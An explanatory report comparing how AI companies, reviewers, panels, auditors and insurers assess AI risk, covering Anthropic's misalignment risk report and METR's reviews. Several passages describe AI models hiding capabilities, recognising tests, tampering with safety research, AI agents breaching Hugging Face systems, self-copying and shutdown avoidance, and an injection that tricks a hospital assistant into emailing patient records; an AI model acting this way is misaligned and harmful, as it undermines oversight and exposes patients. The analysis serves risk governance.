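*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compared the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework with the 24 groups of risks in the MIT classification to see how many kinds of risk it covered. OpenAI had chosen three areas for systematic evaluation: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues found that the framework called for some evaluation in three of the 24 groups and some research in another three. It allowed evaluation in the remaining 18 but did not call for it. Those 18 include discrimination, privacy, overreliance and environmental harm.

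OpenAI selected risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The last condition makes it harder for slow harms to qualify. Overreliance on AI, which one panellist in the expert survey feared because it grows unnoticed, would be hard to include on that basis. The second-language patients' longer wait is easy to measure but would probably not count as severe. OpenAI describes the framework as one part of its safety work, so a missing risk may get attention elsewhere in the company, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether it does.

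The dividing lines for severity also differ widely from one document to another:

| Where the term comes from | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| The survey of 272 experts, "catastrophic" | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

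If an AI model carried out a cyberattack on its own that killed 300 people and destroyed $5 billion of property, California would call it a catastrophe. OpenAI would consider it too small to count as "severe harm", and the survey's panellists would have rated it "severe", one level below catastrophic.

Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly each one pushes someone to act, from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand". They found that the framework demands no evaluation of any risk, and that the chief executive can reject the safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

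The first of these findings is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers define a demand as something nobody can work around, and hardly any company policy would meet that definition. They also conclude that the framework "encourages" the release of models with "medium" capabilities, partly because OpenAI had dropped that label as having no operational role, but "allows" would be a fairer word. Their point about the chief executive is harder to answer, since outsiders can learn little about what the company will do from a limit that one person can lift.

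### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It deals with misalignment (a model having aims its developer didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but leaves out harms such as unemployment. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

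The danger in question is an AI system with wide access inside an organisation that tampers with its work, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic traces eight pathways to such harm and divides misalignment into three kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Present, but expected harm is low | Likely |
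| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Two further claims are that the eight pathways cover the important dangers and that the risk from someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low. The report's first claim, which supports most of the others, is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown any.

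The report also lists ways its argument could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, those capabilities could increase suddenly with scale, and models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, reviews the assessment. Jackson and colleagues' worry about using AI systems to judge similar ones applies to this review.

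### What METR could see and what it concluded

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They saw some examples left out of the public version, and these affected their view of the safeguards. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but had little chance to check whether the evidence was accurate or complete.

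Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. Readers still have to trust that the reviewers didn't soften anything in advance.

The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to give models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

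Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments that a frontier model is safe: it can't cause the harm (inability), safeguards would stop it (control), or it is unlikely to try (alignment). Anthropic uses all three, while Jurkovic and colleagues mostly trust the inability argument.

That preference makes some sense. Repeated failure at long, difficult tasks is fairly direct evidence of a model's limits, whereas a model may behave well in a test because it recognised the test. But inability arguments have a similar weakness, because a model could also hide what it can do.

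### The same rating for different reasons

Anthropic and METR both concluded that the risk was low, but Anthropic relied on evidence about alignment and METR on the models' limits. The reviewers didn't accept much of Anthropic's argument, so for anyone who shares their doubts, the conclusion rests mainly on the models' limits. The agreement between Anthropic and METR would be more reassuring if both arguments were sound, because either might then be enough if the other failed.

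A simplified calculation shows why this matters for the next model. The figures are invented, and the risk is the product of the three probabilities:

| | Model has harmful aims | It is able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer, current model | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Company, next model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
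| Reviewer, next model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The company and the reviewer give the same risk estimate for the current model. When a more capable model arrives, both put its ability to do much damage at 50%, yet their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100. They already disagreed, but this didn't affect the result while the reviewer thought the model was too weak to do much damage.

A regulator who saw only the two "low" ratings might approve the next model because of them. The regulator would need to read the reasons to learn that the reviewer's rating no longer applies once models become much more capable, and that the company should use the time before then to gather better evidence about aims and safeguards.

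METR had already reached a similar conclusion in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because its own evaluations, and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported the conclusion.

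Giving outside reviewers better access doesn't necessarily bring their views closer to the company's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which the October reviewers had not had. In November, using a private version of the August report and extensive internal data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a point on which it differed from Anthropic.

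The greater access also made the reasons for METR's conclusions harder for others to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

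## Bodies that could run a common procedure

METR could check Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic chose what the reviewers saw and could have vetoed their October review. A body that ran one procedure for every company would need a stronger position, which would depend on who appointed and paid it, what evidence it could demand and whether anyone had to act on its findings.

### Two panels of scientists

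Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a team of more than 30 writers. Specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over the text, so governments can't delete sentences they object to.

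The writers synthesise existing research and make no policy recommendations. They cannot order a company to hand over its test results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Montreal research institute, provide the secretariat.

The 2026 edition is also narrower than the previous one. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to others, such as the UN's panel. Those concerns would include the longer triage waits of the hospital's second-language patients.

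The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years. They must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres said the members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

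The panel's scope is close to holistic, although its mandate excludes military uses. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains, including the economy, security, human rights and democracy, and child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also work quickly. In September it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping the agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. But the panel has no right to demand a company's logs, so its evidence depends on what companies and other researchers disclose.

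The panel is funded by existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The resolution invites companies to contribute, so an AI developer could help fund the panel that assesses its products, but the UN must make voluntary contributions public. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and no government has to act on it.

Some governments don't accept the panel's authority. A US official objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel's members and said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the US and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided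 vote*.

### What the climate panel does differently

Many proposals for AI draw on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares it with the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the IPCC, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the chapters. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, while the AI panel reports every year. The UN doesn't review or approve the AI panel's findings.

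IPCC authors also use words for likelihood that have fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

A separate confidence rating, from very low to very high, reflects how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree, so readers can tell a well-supported estimate of 70% from a guess of 70%.

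An AI panel could adopt this common scale for likelihood immediately, but people using it could still rate the same risk differently. The two hospitals disagreed about the same triage error because one measured likelihood per patient and the other per year. On this scale, the error is "exceptionally unlikely" for any single patient, but each hospital's chance of at least one such error in a year is about 86%, which is "likely". The scale also leaves out severity, so the 272 experts' estimate of a one in five chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to catastrophe would count as "unlikely".

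The IPCC's critics say that government approval makes it cautious. Governments approve the summary line by line and by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues said that this process exposes the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure because frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down risks.

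Government pressure is probably only part of the explanation. In 2007 the IPCC left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its range for sea-level rise because scientists had too little basis for estimating them. A panel without governments could make the same choice about an AI risk that nobody can quantify. Approval also has an advantage that the AI panel gives up by avoiding the haggling. A government that has accepted a summary line by line will find it awkward to dismiss later.

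Independence from governments doesn't guarantee independence from industry. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The limit of two members per employer doesn't prevent this.

### Government institutes and standards bodies

A government institute can test a model itself, which neither panel does. In April 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Ministers oversee the institute and taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need developers' money. But the UK set it up without a legal power to demand access to models, so it relies on developers to cooperate.

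Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers make the Commission's AI Office the strongest candidate to run a common procedure within the EU.

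The AI Office would probably need outside help to use these powers on many models at once. The European think tank interface wants it to accredit a network of independent assessors, with public grants to build their capacity. Accreditation would let the AI Office check the assessors' competence and protect the commercial secrets that developers share with them.

Standards bodies write procedures but don't usually run them. For example, ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a private firm certifies that a company follows it, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, is working on this last step. Even with that check, a certificate can show only that a company meets the standard's requirements.

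Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a single standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises US stockbrokers.

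Brokers fund that authority through fees, and AI developers might fund theirs in a similar way. But most US brokers that deal with the public must belong to the authority, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees its rules. Without a similar legal duty to belong, an AI developer that disliked a test result could leave the body that ran the test.

### Auditors under the White House accord

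On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Its four commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, but originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

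The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The controls are also narrow. They are meant to monitor models' alignment so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That aim is relevant to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, but a company could meet it without examining discrimination or job losses.

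Some auditors have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both stand to gain because rules on who may audit would keep out cheaper rivals, and Desai's firm sells AI assurance.

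Their argument still holds. Suppose one auditor charges $2 million and spends three months testing a model, while another charges $100,000 and spends a week reading the company's policies. If both count as an external audit, a company that wants only to meet the deadline will hire the second. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding duty to hire an auditor would do little to fix this unless the rules also specified what an audit must include.

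An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to do so, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month. The requirement should make it harder for a developer to drop auditing after a bad result. But a yearly audit may come too late for some models, because developers often replace them within months.

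### The UK's plan for an assurance market

The UK government wants to improve the supply of assessors. It calls their work "assurance", which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the UK market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts that this contribution could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms make up a small part of the market.

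The UK government consulted assurance firms and found that they struggled with quality, shortages of skilled staff, access to information and the speed of change in AI, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. The government's plan has four parts: a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, work on what information assessors need, and a fund for new methods, worth £11 million according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium, whose tasks include developing a professional code of ethics.

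The code will be voluntary, and so far the work on information access consists of mapping needs and good practice. Neither lets an assessor demand a document that a company wants to keep secret, so the plan could produce better-trained assessors who still see only what their clients show them.

### How outside assessment can go wrong

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 analysis by the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that third-party assessment could overlook the most important ways harm comes about, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

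All three problems could arise with the hospital's triage system. An auditor might test the model's accuracy in a laboratory but never check whether busy nurses catch its errors. The auditor might measure missed heart attacks but ignore the longer wait for patients who are speaking a second language. If one of those patients sued, the supplier might cite the audit as evidence that it had been careful.

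The group's real example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can decide that its own tool doesn't qualify. Under a common procedure, somebody other than the company would need to decide which systems are covered.

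Even a well-designed law can't make up for the lack of an assessment method. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* points out that tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to, that people may use a system in unexpected ways, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. An outside assessor has a weaker conflict of interest than the developer but faces the same technical problems.

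The conflict of interest also remains. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations that may come to depend financially on the companies they evaluate. An auditor with two large clients, for example, can hardly afford to lose one over a critical assessment.

### What insurers could add

Insurers have the opposite incentive, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They can ask for evidence before they offer cover, and refuse or charge more if they don't get it. Some already consider assurance when deciding whom to cover, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, by the UK technology trade body techUK.

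Suppose the hospital has a 2% chance each year of a €5 million claim over its triage system. The insurer must charge €100,000 a year to break even. If better checks halve the chance, the insurer can take €50,000 off the premium, so a €30,000 audit is worth paying for even if no law requires it.

But an insurer sets premiums by the claims it expects to pay, not by the harm done. If second-language patients rarely sue over a longer wait, the wait adds almost nothing to the premium. An insurer with €10 billion also has little financial reason to distinguish a €100 billion loss from a €10 billion one, because it can't pay out more than it has. Insurers could usefully assess ordinary, frequent losses, where they also have the records to check their estimates, but they are poor candidates for assessing discrimination or catastrophe.

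### Proposals from the risk-modelling workshop

Jackson and colleagues' workshop produced several proposals for how assessors should work, whoever employs them.

Participants wanted to separate advice from auditing, so that no organisation audits a developer it has also served. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some outside assessors who check a developer's safety claims and others who add expertise or design special tests when the developer's own staff are stretched. One firm could easily do both, and if it designed a test and later audited the results, it would be judging its own work.

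Accounting shows the risk of letting assessors sell other services to the companies they assess. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for the energy company Enron as from auditing it, and Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms.

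Separation works better if the company doesn't choose its auditor. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of auditors as a subject for research. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer and draw an auditor by lot from an approved list, so an auditor wouldn't lose its next job over a harsh report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* makes a related proposal for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

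Some participants thought developers should still produce the basic risk model, which outsiders would then challenge with independent information. This puts most of the work on the people who know the system best. It may also lead reviewers to look mainly where the developer has already looked.

Another proposal is tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. In the earlier example, an attacker could trick a hospital assistant into emailing patient records, past a filter that ran on the same AI model. The public could learn that the two safeguards shared a weakness, accredited assessors could see the estimated probabilities, and only a security agency would see the text that fooled the model. The public would have to trust the assessors on the details, as it did when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment.

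Participants also proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who report a risk in good faith. A company that reveals a danger before it has a fix may invite lawsuits, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Outside researchers need protection too. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a 2024 open letter in which over 350 signatories asked for a safe harbour for people who test AI systems independently. The protection would need limits, or a company could report a known defect, leave it in place and escape liability for any injuries it causes.

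Aviation shows how such limits can work. NASA, the US space agency, runs a confidential reporting system for flight safety. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA, which removes the names, looks for patterns and issues warnings. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise the pilot for an unintentional mistake, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

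According to Jackson and colleagues, this channel arose because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. They suggest a similar one for AI, run by a trusted body outside both government and industry. It would also help with the shortage of data that limits risk models, since reports of near misses could show how often safeguards fail. However, there are far fewer AI companies than pilots, so removing the name from a report may not hide who sent it.

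### One central body or several

The candidates answer the four questions very differently:

| Body | Who appoints it | Evidence it can demand | Who pays | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly | None | UN and public donations | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | None by law | Taxpayers | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Documents and access to models | Taxpayers | Developers, on the Commission's orders |
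| Auditors under the accord | The company | Depends on the contract | The company | Nobody by law |
| Insurers | The customer chooses | Whatever they make a condition of cover | The customer | The customer, to keep its cover |

The UN panel has the broadest membership but the least power. The AI Office has the most power, but only within the EU and only over some of the risks. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar trade-off: broad participation makes a body more legitimate but slower and easier to pressure, while a small specialist body can act faster but may struggle to win trust or gain access.

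A single central body could apply one scale to every model, making results easier to compare, and companies couldn't shop around for a lenient assessor. But if it overlooked a risk, no other assessor would be there to notice, and a government or company that wanted low estimates would have only one body to influence. The votes at the UN also make a single worldwide body unlikely soon.

Several bodies can catch one another's mistakes if they fail for different reasons. Two auditors who rely on the same misleading document from the developer may miss the same flaw.

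These sources also agree partly because they draw on the same small number of experts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter of that report and co-wrote the cyberattack models, the scoring of twelve safety frameworks and the workshop paper. This overlap is not improper, but it makes agreement among these sources weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

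It is probably better to centralise the definitions but keep the judgments separate. One body could maintain the categories of harm, the meaning of each likelihood term and the reporting form. Several assessors would use that form and publish their results separately. Developers would neither choose the assessors nor pay them directly. Governments would decide how much risk to accept, because the scientific panels avoid policy recommendations and no auditor has the authority to make that decision. US aviation has a similar division, with one agency that writes the rules and certifies aircraft and a separate one that investigates crashes and can criticise the first.

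## Why technical, ethical and policy experts disagree about method

Assessors who share definitions and a reporting form can still fill in the form differently. Suppose four people at the hospital disagree about whether to switch on the triage system. The engineer expects nurses to catch most of its errors, but the ethicist doesn't. The lawyer distrusts any error rate that comes from experts' guesses instead of records. The policy maker accepts the figures but thinks that missing a case of discrimination would be much worse than delaying the launch. A month's trial could show how many errors nurses catch, but it wouldn't settle how far to trust experts' guesses or how much worse discrimination is than delay.

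### Disagreements about facts

If experts disagree because they have different information, sharing it should bring their views closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in spring 2023 with the 22 worried and sceptical people mentioned earlier. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the other half were AI researchers and generalists concerned about the risk. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

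They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI after GPT-4's release, not to the debate. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

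Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their estimates by 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

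The concerned group and the sceptics both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed to the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Evidence that would decide between these starting points seems unlikely to appear before 2030.

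The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show how far apart experts are in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, also recommended many of the concerned participants. AI has since progressed faster than either camp expected. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts predicted 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. This may not have brought the camps much closer, because their disagreement didn't depend much on progress in many AI capabilities.

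*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that gives more support to the information explanation. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers. The 111 who responded rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

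| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters, one from people who saw AI as a tool they could control and one from people who saw it as an agent that might escape control. The least worried respondents also knew least about the arguments for worrying. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

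Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their concern may explain their familiarity with these concepts rather than result from it. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning ideas. Probably only seven of them answered these questions, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

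The two studies are compatible because hearing an argument explained for the first time may change someone's mind, while another 80 hours of discussion does little to persuade someone who has already heard it and wasn't convinced.

Debate can be useful even when nobody changes sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had done research with an opponent reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned when each side's theory applied. Risk assessors could look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind. If the engineer and the ethicist agree beforehand on how many errors nurses would have to catch, the trial can settle their argument.

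### Probabilities without a track record

The lawyer's objection to guesses applies most strongly to p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives experts' guesses from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

Critics of such numbers have a good case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there are no past cases to learn from and no standard method of calculation. Unlike weather forecasters, people making predictions for 2100 can't point to a record of success, because most evidence on the accuracy of expert forecasts covers events within about two years.

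Defenders reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a €100,000 safeguard would protect the hospital for a year against a faulty update that would cost €20 million. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of the update is above 0.5% (100,000 ÷ 20,000,000). If the hospital wants to minimise its expected costs and doesn't buy the safeguard, it is acting as if the chance were lower. Writing down the number lets others challenge it. Jackson and colleagues add that without probabilities it is hard to rank safeguards, set thresholds or compare policies.

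This reply is weaker for decisions that don't depend on expected loss. The hospital might have a rule against any risk that could close its emergency department, however unlikely. Governments have banned chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines by treaty because they consider some risks intolerable, without needing to know how likely the weapons were to be used in a given year.

The two kinds of assessor would write different things about the faulty update:

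| | Assessor who avoids probabilities | Assessor who states them |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "It has never happened here, but two other hospitals had near misses" | 0.1% to 2% a year, with reasons |
| Main uncertainty | "Nobody has tested the backup procedure" | The same, plus how a test would change the range |
| Advice | Keep a manual backup, because some harm would be irreversible | Buy the safeguard if the chance is above 0.5% |

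They could both accept the break-even figure of 0.5%, because calculating it doesn't require knowing the real chance. They would then only have to ask whether the chance is above or below it. If every plausible estimate were above 2%, the hospital could buy the safeguard without settling on a number. Here the range of estimates includes 0.5%, so the hospital needs either better evidence or a rule for choosing without that evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly presents scenarios that match different experts' guesses without predicting which is right.

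Calculating a break-even figure requires a measure of harm, which lawyers often don't have. In *Challenges in Digital Compliance*, Kokoulina compares rights with financial risk, where analysts can at least measure how much prices fluctuate. Harm to rights depends much more on context. There is also little material to study, because EU law doesn't require organisations to publish their full data protection or fundamental rights assessments. The track record is therefore missing partly because of a political choice, which lawmakers could change.

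### How much evidence is enough

The policy maker's position raises a problem philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

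Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that the triage system discriminates against second-language patients. Fixing the system when nothing is wrong has a cost F, and missing real discrimination has a cost M. If *p* is the chance of discrimination, the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M, and the expected cost of an unnecessary fix is (1 − p) × F. The hospital should therefore act if:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

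The engineer and the policy maker can agree on the evidence and still disagree about what the hospital should do. If the engineer thinks both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%, so the hospital should leave the system alone. If the policy maker thinks a miss is nine times worse, the threshold is 10%, so the hospital should act.

Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability, such as 30%, and let somebody else decide what to do. That way, unelected engineers don't have to decide how bad discrimination is, and users with different stakes can set their own standards of proof. An emergency department and an app that recommends pharmacies might use the same language model but need different standards.

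Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted that figure, which also requires enough evidence. Heather Douglas took the argument further in 2000 by showing that values can affect the work long before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone who counts every borderline slide as a tumour will tend to overestimate the danger, and someone who counts none will tend to underestimate it.

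The same thing can happen at the hospital. If 40 out of 1,000 second-language patients clearly waited too long and the records of another 30 are ambiguous, the share of harmful waits is 4% or 7%, depending on whether the assessors count the ambiguous records as harmful waits.

A follower of Jeffrey can report both figures, which works well for one choice. But a large assessment contains many such choices, and 20 yes-or-no choices allow more than a million combinations. Jeffrey's advice is sound for the final decision, which assessors can usually leave to the hospital. It is much less practical for the small choices that produce the estimate, so somebody needs to set rules for those.

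### Two ways to divide the work

US regulators faced this problem in the 1970s, when they fought with industry and campaigners over chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the scientific work from the policy decisions. The National Research Council published that study as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book.

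The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management, by which it meant only weighing the options for dealing with a danger and choosing one. But it didn't claim that assessment was free of policy. When data are missing, assessors have to choose how to fill the gap, for instance by using the effects of high doses to estimate the effects of low ones. The committee wanted all federal agencies to write down such choices in advance, as "inference guidelines".

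Guidelines still involve the value judgments that Douglas described, but people can debate those judgments openly before anyone knows which product will benefit. Under an AI guideline, assessors might have to assume that two safeguards running on the same model will fail together unless tests show otherwise. Under another, they might have to count ambiguous patient records as harmful waits.

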